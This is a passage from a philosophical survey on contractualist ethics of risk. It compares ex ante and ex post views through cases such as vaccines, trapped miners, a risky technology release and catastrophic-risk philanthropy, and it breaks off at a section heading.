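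For someone with four years left, the testing would save only about three hours of expected life, and the person would lose a day to the delay. The old person should want immediate release, and the younger one the delay. Everyone agrees that the technology should come out at some point, but no option is best for everybody, so the ex ante Pareto principle no longer determines which to choose. If we compare complaints one by one, the old person's complaint against waiting is worth about 21 hours and the younger person's complaint against immediate release about 7.5. On these numbers, the makers should release the technology immediately, at ten times the risk.

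### When interests conflict in advance

Frick's example of such a conflict is called Miners. A miner named Jones is trapped in a shaft and will die without help. Rescuing him would be very expensive, and the same money could instead fund safety work that cuts the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of the mine's 100 other workers. On average, the safety work would save two lives and the rescue would save one.

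Frick thinks the managers should rescue Jones, and again argues from a simpler case. If they had to choose between saving Ann from certain death and cutting Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%, they should clearly save Ann. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as Bob. If everyone has 40 years left, Jones stands to lose all 40, while each of the others stands to lose about 290 days in expectation. So Jones's complaint is 50 times as strong as anyone else's, and contractualists do not add the others' complaints together.

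According to Frick, an ex post contractualist would have to let Jones die. Someone dies either way, so the strongest complaints are equal, and the larger number of deaths breaks the tie. Frick objects that no miner is worse placed than Bob, so the presence of 99 others must be strengthening the complaint of whoever dies. He regards this as a hidden form of aggregation across possible worlds. Ex post contractualists can reply that the safety work would save two lives only on average. Rüger puts the chance that it would save at least two people at about 60%.

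An ex ante contractualist's advice here also depends on when the managers ask for it. Suppose that they had consulted all 101 miners before the accident, when everyone knew that one of them would be trapped but not who. Promising a rescue would cut each miner's risk of death by about one percentage point, and promising the safety work by about two, so every miner should have preferred the safety work. An ex ante contractualist would therefore recommend the safety work before the accident but rescuing Jones after the shaft collapses. Frick can say that new information has given Jones a stronger claim, but Jones might equally have to accept a policy that was in his interest when the managers adopted it.

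Public health has a similar conflict, known as Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox, between helping the greatest number and helping the people most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism fits common moral judgments in many cases of this kind, however we interpret the probabilities. John doubts that it can fit all of them, and concludes that it offers important considerations for an ethics of risk but is not a complete ethics of risk.

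Frick makes a similar concession. If there were 1,000 other miners instead of 100, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Each miner's complaint would be as weak as before, so on the ex ante view the managers should still rescue Jones. Frick admits that the view "goes too far" here. At some number of expected deaths, which may be more or fewer than 20, the managers should let Jones die. Frick proposes scaling back the ambitions of contractualism and letting other moral principles help decide such cases. One such principle, Frick suggests, is to consider the effects on people's well-being in general, which here include "a much greater loss of life".

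Scanlon had said that contractualism covers only part of morality, but Frick needs a principle from outside contractualism even within that part, which concerns what people owe to each other. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could also appeal to such a principle whenever their own view gives bad results. In Release, the result depends on the principle's content. If it concerns total well-being, it supports release whenever everyone's prospects improve, because the expected total also improves. If it gives separate weight to lost lives, the 8,000 expected deaths at a risk of one in a million count against release. But then the 1,000 expected deaths under Vaccine 2 also count against choosing it over Vaccine 1, under which no child dies. Frick would need a principle strong enough to outweigh Jones's claim at some number of miners, but not so strong that it overturns the choice of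 Vaccine 2.

### A rule for regulators

Another way to deal with people who expect to lose from an activity is to change it until they no longer do. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Christopher Morgan-Knapp (2015) proposes that regulators permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Presidents Reagan, Clinton and Obama had directed US federal agencies by executive order to maximise net benefits to society. Morgan-Knapp wants a more cautious standard and thinks ex ante contractualism can supply one.

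Morgan-Knapp accepts part of Fried's case against contractualism. Suppose an agency lets factories emit a pollutant that gives each of a million people a one-in-500,000 chance of fatal cancer. About two people will die. If everyone shares the risks and benefits equally and each expects to gain, nobody can reasonably refuse, and the contractualist reaches the same decision as an agency that maximises expected benefit. But he thinks Fried overlooked what happens when we can tell in advance who stands to lose.

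Morgan-Knapp's example is fracking, in which companies break up underground rock to extract gas. He expects to lose from it because his land is too small to interest a gas company and drilling nearby would put his health and prosperity at risk. His objection would stand even if shareholders and gas customers gained more than he lost. But if everyone who expected to lose from an activity could veto it, regulators could permit almost nothing, and Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, could stop all flights.

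The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had suggested assessing whole sectors of society, such as transport or health care, so that a person who loses from one risk might gain from others. Morgan-Knapp replies that the Amish may lose from the whole transport sector, and argues that regulators should instead turn expected losers into expected winners, either by reducing their risks or by giving them a share of the benefits. A gas company might have to build stronger well casings than a cost-benefit analysis would recommend, because a family whose water is at risk gains nothing from the company's savings on a cheaper casing. A tax on air travel could pay for better medical care or schools for the Amish.

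This rule is stricter than a comparison of complaints. If we compare one person's complaint with another's, the hermit in Release gets nothing, because anyone who would gain a day from the technology has a stronger complaint. Under Morgan-Knapp's rule, the hermit must receive something worth at least 21 minutes before a release with a one-in-a-million risk can go ahead.

In other cases the rule makes release easier to justify, because the winners can compensate the losers. In the earlier example of a 1% risk, each young person expected to lose 138 days, each old person expected to gain 70, and there were three old people for every young one. Comparing complaints ruled out release. But if each old person could transfer the equivalent of 46 days to the young, each young person would break even and each old person would still gain 24 days. This calculation leaves open whether money could buy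 a young person 138 days' worth of good life.

Morgan-Knapp describes several ways of paying people after an accident. Companies could be liable for the harm they cause even when they have taken every required precaution. Because a very dangerous firm may be unable to pay, regulators could make companies contribute to a victims' fund in advance. They could also require companies to buy bonds that would cover the worst case, with any money the victims did not need returned. These schemes all depend on there being survivors. Morgan-Knapp notes that later payments cannot help people who gain nothing from an activity and may die almost instantly, so these people may have to receive their benefits when the risk is taken. In Release, a victims' fund would be worthless because the event that triggered the payments would leave nobody to collect them. People would have to be compensated beforehand,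 or later if nothing went wrong.

Another worry is that companies would have a reason to put dangerous projects in poor communities, which would be cheaper to compensate because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Morgan-Knapp answers that these communities could not expect to lose from the projects and might gain, and that governments should address past injustice through the overall distribution of resources. That is a fair point about any single project, but over time the practice could leave poor people facing most of a country's dangers.

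### Wronging people who come to no harm

Frick and Morgan-Knapp mostly ask when a risk is permissible, while Rahul Kumar's *Risking and Wronging* (2015) is about what an unjustified risk does to the person exposed to it. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* summarises Kumar's contractualist account, on which one person wrongs another by failing to treat them as someone with the standing to be owed a justification. If so, a factory owner who exposes the neighbours to a danger that nobody could justify to them has apparently wronged them all, even if none falls ill.

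James leaves room for a different answer, on which the people wronged are those who are eventually injured. They can object that someone acted while in a position to know that a person in their situation would probably get hurt. This answer works well for aviation or a busy road, but in Release at one in a million, the makers know that probably nobody will get hurt. If the release was unjustified but turned out well, no one would have a personal grievance on James's answer, whereas eight billion people would have one on Kumar's account. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) extends that account to people who will live in the further future.

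### People who dislike risk

All the calculations so far assume that people should care only about expected utility. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects that people's attitudes to risk differ widely, and that some people could reasonably reject the levels of risk that an ex ante contractualist would allow. It draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that a rational person may care more about avoiding bad outcomes than expected utility theory permits.

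One simple way to represent such caution is to weight the good outcome by the square of its probability. A cautious Ann would then value Vaccine 2 at 0.999² × 10, or about 9.98, which is well above 8, so the result in Frick's original case doesn't change. In the version of Release that raises everyone's life from 8 to 10, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 10.6%. For small risks, the required benefit roughly doubles, so a cautious person with 40 years left would want 42 extra minutes of life, instead of 21, in return for a one-in-a-million chance of death.

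More extreme attitudes to risk are a bigger problem for contractualists. Someone might refuse any avoidable increase in the risk of death in exchange for comfort, however great. Contractualists could treat such caution as a personal quirk and give it little weight. It is harder to dismiss someone who wants twice the usual benefit for accepting a risk of death, since that attitude is common and seems sane.

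The article proposes working out a population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it. This takes account of cautious people but does not guarantee that they will find the result acceptable. Suppose half the population would accept up to a 2% chance of catastrophe in return for the technology, and the other half would accept no more than one in 10,000. The simple average of those limits is just over 1%, so a 0.9% risk would be permitted. That is 90 times the most the cautious half would accept, and each of them could ask why other people's risk preferences should determine the risk they must bear.

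## Objections from unidentified victims, 2015 to 2021

Frick ranks Vaccine 3 last because the authorities know which 1,000 children it cannot help. In Rüger's version of the case, tests have shown that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of the million children, but the computer system breaks down before anyone sees the names, and nobody can recover them. As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, just as under Vaccine 2. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3, and should choose either of them over Vaccine 1, which saves every child's life.

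Critics of the ex ante view have argued, in several forms, that a victim's complaint should not disappear just because nobody knows who the victim is. In the vaccine case, the same 1,000 children will die whether or not the authorities know their names. When the authorities had the names, each child had a complaint strong enough to rule out the vaccine, and it is hard to see how losing the names to a computer fault could weaken that complaint.

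Frick accepted the vaccine in a similar case, where an expensive test could identify the children. He thinks the authorities could tell each child that, given reasonable limits on spending to learn more, the vaccine is very likely to help. Rüger replies with a case of two such vaccines, each of which will fail for a different, unknown 1,000 children. The authorities pick one at random and then recover the names for that vaccine only. By Frick's reasoning they should now switch, because 1,000 named children face certain death under the vaccine they picked and no named child does under the other. Rüger thinks switching would be an unnecessary second lottery, biased in favour of the children whose names happened to be recovered.

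### Dust, Wheel and Guns

In *Risking life and limb* (2015), Otsuka used a series of cases, which Steuwer retells, to test how far the objection extends. A comet is heading for the American Midwest, carrying a pathogen that will kill millions of people. The government can stop it in two ways, each with a side effect.

In the Dust case, one of two methods will cost Bob Johnson of Boca Raton, Florida, a leg. The other will release a dust cloud over California's forty million people, exactly one of whom, nobody knows who, has a genetic predisposition that makes the dust fatal. For a Californian with 40 years left, a one-in-forty-million risk of death is an expected loss of about 32 seconds. Johnson's complaint is far stronger than that, so an ex ante contractualist should choose to release the dust, even though it will certainly kill someone. Most people think Johnson should lose the leg instead.

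Adding up the Californians' complaints can give that answer, since forty million losses of 32 seconds make 40 years. But the same method requires adding up the football viewers' disappointments, which would mean leaving Jones under the transmitter. Otsuka replies that one actual Californian will lose all 40 years, whereas nobody suffers the viewers' combined disappointment. The government can even describe this person as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", though it can't name them.

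In Wheel, the government's second option places everyone in California under a roulette wheel in the sky, which will drop a ball and kill exactly one person. The wheel is indeterministic, so nothing about the Californians or the wheel settles in advance who will die. If the government takes Johnson's leg instead, the wheel never spins, and there is no fact about whom it would have killed. Otsuka still thinks Johnson should lose the leg. According to Otsuka, we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, which is 100% in Wheel, and not by the chance that a particular person will.

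Steuwer thinks Johnson could fairly ask whose life his leg had saved. That question has an answer in Dust, even if nobody knows it, but it will never have one in Wheel.

In the case called Guns, the government can shoot down the comet with an automated system that also aims a gun at each Californian. Each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing, so it is no longer certain that somebody will die.

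| | Wheel | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one death | 100% | 63% |
| Chance of at least two deaths | 0% | 26% |
| Chance of at least three deaths | 0% | 8% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |

### The complaint of whoever is worst off

To apply the ex post view to Guns, Steuwer suggests ranking everyone in each possible outcome by the strength of their complaint. "The worst-off Californian" is whoever ranks first, and different people hold that place in different outcomes. We then discount the complaint at each place by how unlikely its holder is to be harmed. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of dying, so if death means losing 40 years, the complaint is worth about 25 years. The second worst-off Californian's complaint is worth about ten and a half years, and the third's about three. The first complaint is presumably still stronger than Johnson's, so he loses his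 leg here too.

Ex post contractualists disagree about how to treat complaints further down the ranking. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, supposes that Ann and Bob each face a 50% risk of death. We can either ensure that exactly one of them dies or make their risks independent, which leaves a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. Otsuka would be indifferent, since the expected number of deaths is one either way. Rüger prefers the independent risks because they reduce the chance that anyone dies from 100% to 75%, and he objects that counting expected deaths brings in the aggregation that contractualists reject. Steuwer, by contrast, sees no reason why Bob's death should matter less because Ann has also died.

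Discounting each kind of harm separately causes a further problem, which Joe Horton has also raised. Suppose one person is sure to suffer one of a hundred different serious injuries, all equally likely. Each injury alone supports a complaint at only 1% of its full strength, although somebody is certain to be badly hurt. Rüger proposes finding the strongest complaint in each possible outcome, whatever the injury, averaging these complaints weighted by probability, and choosing the option with the lowest average.

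Frick objects in the miners case that other people's risks cannot strengthen one victim's complaint, and this objection applies to the vaccines too. In Suikkanen's example, Clara is the only child at risk, takes Vaccine 2 because it is her best chance, and dies. Frick thinks she has no complaint, so it would be odd if she had a full-strength complaint in a group of a million just because somebody was certain to die.

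Suikkanen lists Sune Holm (2018) alongside Otsuka as a defender of the argument that certain loss strengthens the complaint. An ex post contractualist could also say that Clara has a complaint even when she is the only child. Perhaps her death always gives her a full-strength complaint, and the good odds only explain why giving her the vaccine was reasonable. That would make the two cases consistent, but it would also make it harder to explain why a guardian should choose Vaccine 2 for a single child. Suikkanen reports that Holm gives the familiar response to the air travel objection, that a ban would also cause deaths.

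### Twenty-six glass boxes

Rüger's best-known case is the simplest form of the objection. A villain has locked 26 hostages, named Ann to Zeta, in separate glass boxes. The last box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires one shot at the last box, killing the person inside, or one at each of the other 25. The heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack, and the debris will permanently disfigure the 25 people inside. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. On a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, life with the disfigurement is 9.5.

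If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, any contractualist will tell you to save her, because she stands to lose 10 and each of the others only 0.5. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which box.

| | Shot at the last box | Shots at the other 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the last box | 0 | 10 |
| Each of the others | 10 | 9.5 |
| Expected utility for each hostage, if nobody knows who is where | 9.62 | 9.52 |

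As far as anyone knows, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the last box. Each hostage's expected utility is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain fires at that box, and 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52, if he fires the 25 shots instead. The shot at the last box gives every hostage better prospects, so under the ex ante Pareto principle you should let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger sees no reason why painting over the glass should make it right to let that person die.

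Rüger also argues that the ex ante view reintroduces aggregation. With 20 people behind heavy glass, the two options would be equally good for each hostage, and with more than 20 the shot at the last box would be better. A utilitarian switches options at the same number, because 20 losses of 0.5 add up to one life. Yet nobody's injury gets worse as the number of hostages rises, and no single person suffers the combined loss.

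Frick calls this kind of reasoning "counting the numbers without aggregating". A defender of the ex ante view can say that each extra hostage lowers everyone else's chance of being in the last box. The number therefore affects what each person can say on their own behalf, without anyone adding one hostage's cuts to another's. Rüger grants that the objection relies on contractualists finding the result unacceptable. If the hostages could speak, all 26 would ask for the shot at the last box, and that counts for something. But the person in the last box would be asking to die, and would withdraw the request at once on learning where they were.

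Frick's defence of rescuing the trapped miner does not help with the boxes, because the hostages all have equal complaints in advance. Adding a principle about general well-being does not help either, since it also favours the shot at the last box. Frick could reply that there is already a fact about who is in the box, and that the 25 shots are really in this person's interests. But there was also a fact about which children the vaccine would not protect, and he did not decide the case of the expensive test on that basis.

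### Foreseeable regret

Rüger also objects that the ex ante view can favour a choice we know we would reject once we learned who the victims were. In a 2017 case from Horton, we must choose whether a villain cuts off one captive's hand or kills ten people picked at random from ten billion others. Each of the ten billion has a one-in-a-billion chance of death, so on the ex ante view the captive has by far the strongest complaint, and we should let the ten die. But a contractualist who knew which ten would die would choose to sacrifice the hand, whoever the ten were. Rüger concludes that we should sacrifice it even before we know, because we should choose one option over another if we prefer every possible result of the first to every possible result of the second.

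Frick replies that if a choice was right given what we knew, learning the victims' names is no reason to regret it or want to reverse it. Rüger answers with one of Frick's own cases, a variant of the forced medical experiments. A doctor holds a lottery among 100 children who cannot walk, then performs experiments that kill the ten who lose and lead to a cure for the other 90. Frick forbids this under his Decomposition Test, which, much like Lenman's test, requires each action in a plan to be justifiable to everyone when someone performs it. Rüger thinks that if we must look ahead in this case, we should also look ahead in the villain's lottery.

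The two cases are not quite alike. The doctor has to do something to ten children he knows, whereas we have nothing further to decide after choosing the villain's lottery. Frick can use this difference to keep his test from applying to every risky policy, but it doesn't explain why we should ignore a change of mind that we know is coming.

### Trouble for the ex post view

Horton's cases also count against the ex post view. Suppose the villain has one captive, who must either lose a hand or take a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Taking the chance is clearly better. Now suppose he holds a billion children captive and will either cut one hand off every child or kill one child at random. An ex post contractualist has to let him cut off a billion hands, because death is worse than losing a hand and one child would certainly die.

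Finally, suppose we decide for each child in turn whether the child loses a hand or receives one of a billion different lottery tickets. At the end, the villain draws a number and kills whoever has that ticket. Each decision looks just like the decision for the single captive, but accepting all billion tickets has the same effect as killing one child at random. Horton argues that a moral view that prohibits an act should also prohibit any series of acts that is equivalent in every way that matters. An ex post contractualist who accepts the ticket for each child violates this principle.

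Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist would reject the tickets. They would consider the chance that somebody dies, which is 100% if every child gets a ticket. On this view, the children should lose their hands whether we decide for them together or one by one. This is consistent, but each child could object that the ticket was by far the better option for them, and that they lost a hand only because other children were in the same position.

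Steuwer makes a similar point with public authorities in place of the villain. A pollutant in California's groundwater will cause everybody to lose a little finger. A chemical would neutralise it but would expose each resident to an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. If the state decides, there is a 63% chance of at least one death, and on the ex post view the state may not use the chemical. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is slightly over 1%, and the county may go ahead. Every other authority may do the same, provided none is much larger. Every resident would then get the chemical at the same risk that the state had no right to impose, and it is hard to identify anyone whom the state would have wronged but the counties would not.

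Alec Walen proposes using both views, judging by prospects when everyone's interests agree in advance and by outcomes when they conflict. He suggests that people can waive a complaint about how things turn out, as patients do when they consent to an operation. Rüger objects that ignorance can make a conflict disappear. Suppose we can either expose 10,000 people to a 10% risk of death or leave a million others almost certain to lose a leg. The two groups' interests conflict. But if nobody knows which group they belong to, each person faces either a 0.1% risk of death or a 99% risk of losing a leg, and everyone prefers the risk of death. Walen's rule would then give a different answer, although the same people stand to be hurt.

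### The doomed and the unlucky

Steuwer's own 2021 solution keeps the ex ante view but discounts complaints only by objective chance, not because we don't know whom the harm will strike. In Dust, a particular Californian's genes already make the cloud fatal to them, so their chance of death is 100%, their complaint counts in full, and Johnson must lose his leg. In Wheel and Guns, each Californian objectively has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying, so Johnson keeps his leg. By the same reasoning, the person in the last glass box has a full-strength complaint, and you should choose the 25 shots.

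Steuwer supports this by imagining what the president could say to the victim of each policy. In one case the president can address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, and in another "the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever he or she may be". Both speeches are meant for one existing person, and knowing the name makes no moral difference. In Wheel, the president can only address "whoever turns out to die". No specific person fits that description before the wheel spins, so the president isn't justifying the policy to anybody. Frick might say that a justification must be addressed to someone we can identify. Steuwer replies that contractualists already idealise by asking what we could justify to people, so they may as well also set aside our ignorance of who those people are.

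This also limits Frick's argument from the single child. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve had argued that a person's interest in a gamble counts for little if it depends on missing information. If a million guardians knew all the facts about their children's genes, the 1,000 whose children the vaccine was bound to fail would refuse it. Steuwer accepts this for hidden victims. But where the outcome is a matter of real chance, even a fully informed guardian would accept a good gamble.

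Steuwer thinks the difference between doomed and unlucky victims matters to us for its own sake. In a possibly untrue story from the Second World War, bomber crews at a base in the South Pacific had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Their commanders could have sent half the pilots on one-way flights with more bombs and less fuel, and spared the other half. This plan would have cut each pilot's risk of death from 75% to 50%, but the commanders rejected it. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if every pilot took off without knowing who had enough fuel, since half would be doomed from the start. An opponent could reply that a fair draw gives each pilot a real 50% chance. Steuwer answers with the Decomposition Test, since the draw is over by take-off and the order to fly condemns particular pilots. This may explain why the commanders refused, but their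 refusal meant that 75 of every 100 pilots would die instead of 50.

The proposal also requires objective chances to exist. Rüger, who like Frick gives the distinction no moral weight, doubts that they do at the physical level. If the laws of physics settle everything in advance, every accident victim seems to have been certain to be harmed from the start. Steuwer replies that an event can be a matter of chance at one level of description even if physics settles it at another. Tiny differences in force determine how a coin lands, but nobody can choose the exact force of a toss. People can only choose to toss the coin, and on that description heads has a chance of one half. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the remaining uncertainty is only ignorance.

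On this account, death in an air crash is usually bad luck, while a fatal allergy to a vaccine is not. Steuwer accepts that a health authority would therefore have to ask whether a rare side effect comes from a random mutation or from the patient's genes, even when the same number of people will die either way.

Large numbers also cause difficulty. If the wheel dropped ten balls, each Californian's risk would still be only one in four million, but ten people would die to save Johnson's leg. Most people would let Johnson lose the leg. Most people would also vaccinate all forty million Californians against a disease that causes a two-month limp, even if the vaccine was likely to kill ten of them. And contractualists would save one person's leg before sparing any number of people a temporary limp. These three judgments form a cycle. Steuwer rejects the first and would save Johnson's leg, since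 any Californian would have to accept a one-in-four-million risk of death to call him an ambulance. Steuwer allows that we may have to set contractualism aside at some higher number of deaths.

In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson later gave another defence of priority for people in known danger. On this view, an increase in someone's chance of survival matters more morally if their chance is low. Saving a trapped miner who would otherwise die can therefore matter more than giving 100 safer miners an extra percentage point each. But Stefánsson also has to specify the kind of chance involved, because if it only measures what we know, the theory implies an aversion to information that Stefánsson considers arguably problematic.

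### Counting both the harm and the risk

In 2019 Suikkanen proposed a version of the ex post view on which people can object both to the harm they suffer and to the risk they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can object to the danger whether or not the gun fires. If it fires, Smith can also object to being shot, which is a much stronger objection.

In Reibetanz's minefield, the labourer's injury counts in full, whoever the labourer is, so you have to get out of bed. In the vaccine case, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 can object to dying and to having faced a 0.1% risk of death. A child given Vaccine 1 can object to a paralysed leg and to having faced a 100% risk of it. Suikkanen holds that if objections based on risk are strong enough, the complaint against Vaccine 1 will be stronger, so Vaccine 2 is the right choice.

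Objections to risk itself would have to be very strong to make the complaint against Vaccine 1 greater than the complaint against Vaccine 2. On Rüger's figures, death is a loss of 10 and a paralysed leg a loss of 2. Suppose each complaint is the loss a child suffers plus the child's expected loss multiplied by a weight w. The complaint against Vaccine 1 is then 2 + 2w, and the complaint against Vaccine 2 is 10 + 0.01w. The first is stronger only if w is more than about 4, so a child would have to object at least four times as strongly to the certainty of losing the use of a leg as to the loss itself.

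Suikkanen treats the freedom to set this weight as an advantage, because some version of the view will match whatever we judge right in such cases. But a contractualist who is unsure what to think about Release cannot use those judgments to set the weight. The view does explain how people could have a grievance even if the technology worked perfectly, since they would still have lived under the risk.

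### Hidden losers in Release

In Release, everyone lives or dies together, so no one is in the position of the Californian with the fatal gene. Learning everyone's names and genes would not reveal a group whose lives the makers were trading for other people's benefit. For the same reason, Rüger's version of the ex post view gives the same complaint, ph, as the ex ante view. Otsuka's version is more demanding because it counts the 8,000 expected deaths, not because the victims are unidentified.

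A different technology might be certain to kill anyone with a rare gene, which one person in a million carries. As far as each person knows, their prospects are the same as in Release with a risk of one in a million, and the expected number of deaths is again 8,000. An ex ante contractualist of Frick's kind should treat the two technologies alike. Otsuka, Rüger and Steuwer would all say that the gene's 8,000 carriers have full-strength complaints against the technology that kills them. Release at that risk will most likely have no victims.

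The objection returns when benefits are unequal. Suppose p is 1%, everyone has 40 years left, and the technology is worth 250 days to those who can use it. One person in ten cannot use it, for genetic reasons that no test can yet detect. Each person's expected loss from the risk is about 146 days. If we knew who the non-users were, each would have a complaint of 146 days against release, while each user's complaint against withholding would be only about 101 days. The non-users' complaints would be stronger, so the makers would have to withhold the technology.

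Since nobody knows who will get nothing, everybody can expect to gain about 77 days, so the ex ante Pareto principle supports release. Steuwer's view opposes release if the 1% is a real chance, because people's genes already settle who will get nothing. At one in a million, these people's complaints would shrink to 21 minutes each and be outweighed even if we knew their names. But at 1%, only our ignorance of who they are prevents 800 million people from having a decisive complaint. Frick's defence of the vaccine relied on reasonable limits to the cost of finding out more, so a cheap genetic test would undermine it here. Without such a test, he would have to maintain that the makers can justify a 1% risk of death to each of the 800 million people who get nothing in return.

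## Risks that kill everyone or no one, 2021 to 2025

Contractualists who refuse to add complaints together usually use examples that set one grave harm against many trivial ones. A one-in-a-million risk of death is harder to classify as grave or trivial. For someone with 40 years left, it amounts to an expected loss of 21 minutes, roughly what a football fan loses when the broadcast is interrupted in Transmitter Room, yet the harm the person risks is death. Philosophers who allow some complaints to add up have to decide whether to treat such a complaint as one about a few lost minutes or one about death. Eight billion complaints about a shared one-in-a-million risk of extinction would count for nothing against a single dying patient on the first view, and for as much as 8,000 deaths on the second.

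### Which complaints may add up

Comparing complaints one by one implies that we should save one person from breaking both legs rather than a million people from breaking one leg each. Few people accept that, but few would let someone die to spare other people a headache, however many there were. Partial aggregation is meant to respect both judgments. In the best-known version, Alex Voorhoeve's, each person's claim is as strong as the harm they stand to suffer. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We leave out the irrelevant claims, add up the rest, weighted by strength, and choose the option with the larger total. Enough lost limbs can therefore outweigh a death, but headaches are too minor to be counted against one.

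Voorhoeve explains which claims are relevant by asking how far people may favour themselves. Nobody is required to die to save a stranger, but it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. People who may not put their own sore throats ahead of a stranger's life may not ask a rescuer to do so either, so their claims do not count, however many of them there are.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

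Emma Curran applied this idea to catastrophes in a working paper, *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), and in its journal version, *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025). She criticizes longtermism, the view that we should focus on improving the very far future because so many people may live in it. She argues that even if future people have complaints, these are usually too weak to matter.

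In her main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. He could instead fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

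If everyone has 40 years left, each patient stands to lose 40 years, and each citizen gains about ten and a half minutes of expected life if Arthur funds the research. An ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one by one has to treat the patients. Someone who accepts partial aggregation must do the same unless this gain is relevant to near-certain death. Curran argues that it isn't. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects. Weighing such changes against a patient's life also seems disrespectful to the patient.

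Her Risky Rescue case supports this. Harry sees a child choking across the road, and only he can help. If he crosses, there is a very small risk that a car he can't see will kill him. Most people would agree that Harry has to cross. Curran turns Voorhoeve's explanation into a test under which a complaint is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly let someone else suffer the greater harm to avoid their own. Harry's small risk fails the test, and Curran concludes that the citizens' risks do too.

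Risky Rescue shows what one person must risk, but it is less clear what follows when many people are put at risk. Suppose that by crossing the road Harry would also expose ten million other people to separate one-in-a-million risks of death. Each of them, in Harry's place, would have to take that risk to save the child. Yet about ten of them would die if he crossed, and it is far from obvious that he should. The step from one person to many is harmless in the case of the football fans, because nobody loses more than fifteen minutes of a match, however many are watching. Curran could correctly reply that counting the ten deaths means looking at outcomes, which is not part of the ex ante view, but this may be a reason to doubt that view.

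The result holds however likely the catastrophe was to begin with. If the country faced a 30% risk and Arthur's money lowered it by one in two million, each citizen's complaint would still be worth ten and a half minutes. Curran argues that people can rarely change the far future with any confidence. She allows for exceptions, such as leaving money in trust, and accepts that the complaints might deserve more weight if future people would otherwise be very badly off.

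Unlike a donor such as Arthur, the makers in Release could avoid the whole risk by withholding the technology. If p were 10%, each person's complaint would be worth four years, which could well be relevant to a patient's complaint worth 40 years.

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, reached a similar conclusion from Taurek's stricter view that the numbers never count. Moreno imagines a philanthropist choosing between funding bed nets against malaria and funding research on keeping AI systems' goals in line with human ones. Once we consider how likely each project is to make a difference to a particular person, refusing to aggregate seems to favour help in the near to medium term.

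### When nobody expects a death

The ex post view might seem to favour the research because it considers the complaints of whoever will die. If the 100 million risks were independent, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. The 50 people it would save would have complaints as strong as the patients', even though nobody could name them, so Arthur should fund the research.

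But the catastrophe Curran has in mind would kill everyone in the country at once. The research has a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million lives and otherwise saves nobody, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by improbability must reduce each of the 100 million complaints by 99.99995%, which leaves them as weak as they were on the ex ante view.

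Steuwer had described this problem in 2021 with a case called Gas, in which a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing all forty million Californians. The expected number of deaths is one, the same as when the roulette wheel in the sky kills exactly one Californian. But someone has a full-strength complaint against the wheel, whereas in Gas everyone's complaint is discounted to about 32 seconds. Steuwer concluded that ex post contractualists cannot both discount complaints in this way and treat equal expected losses alike. They would have to permit the gas in cases where they forbid the wheel, and so would neglect some statistical victims themselves.

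Curran accepts that equal expected losses can deserve different treatment. In her view, expected numbers matter only as a guide to what we can actually expect to happen, because our justification to the people we don't help depends on that. If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he let them die to save about 50 others, but with a shared risk he would have to tell them that he had almost certainly saved nobody. He could still say that he had made 100 million deaths less likely, and people justify flood defences and other protection against rare disasters in this way. Curran acknowledges that her argument probably rules out some of these precautions too, and that critics may treat this as evidence against limits on aggregation.

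Curran credits Kacper Kowalczyk with a possible way around her result, which is to decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. One death is relevant to another, so the citizens' complaints would add up, and after discounting they would be worth 50 deaths. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path over a remote island that has one inhabitant. The route would save passengers a lot of time but put the islander at a tiny risk from falling aircraft. If we judge relevance first, the islander's complaint against death makes the passengers' complaints irrelevant, and nobody may use the route however small the risk. A commenter on an online *Summary: Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* gives a similar reason for discounting at all, which is that without it we couldn't relieve someone's horrid migraine if doing so carried a one-in-100-billion chance of killing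 a bystander.

Curran doesn't say which commitment to give up. She thinks a plausible theory would not let a train kill an unconscious man to spare its passengers a delay, however many passengers there were. She also thinks it would at least permit us to work on preventing catastrophes. She suggests there may be no theory that can consistently do both.

### Texans and New Yorkers

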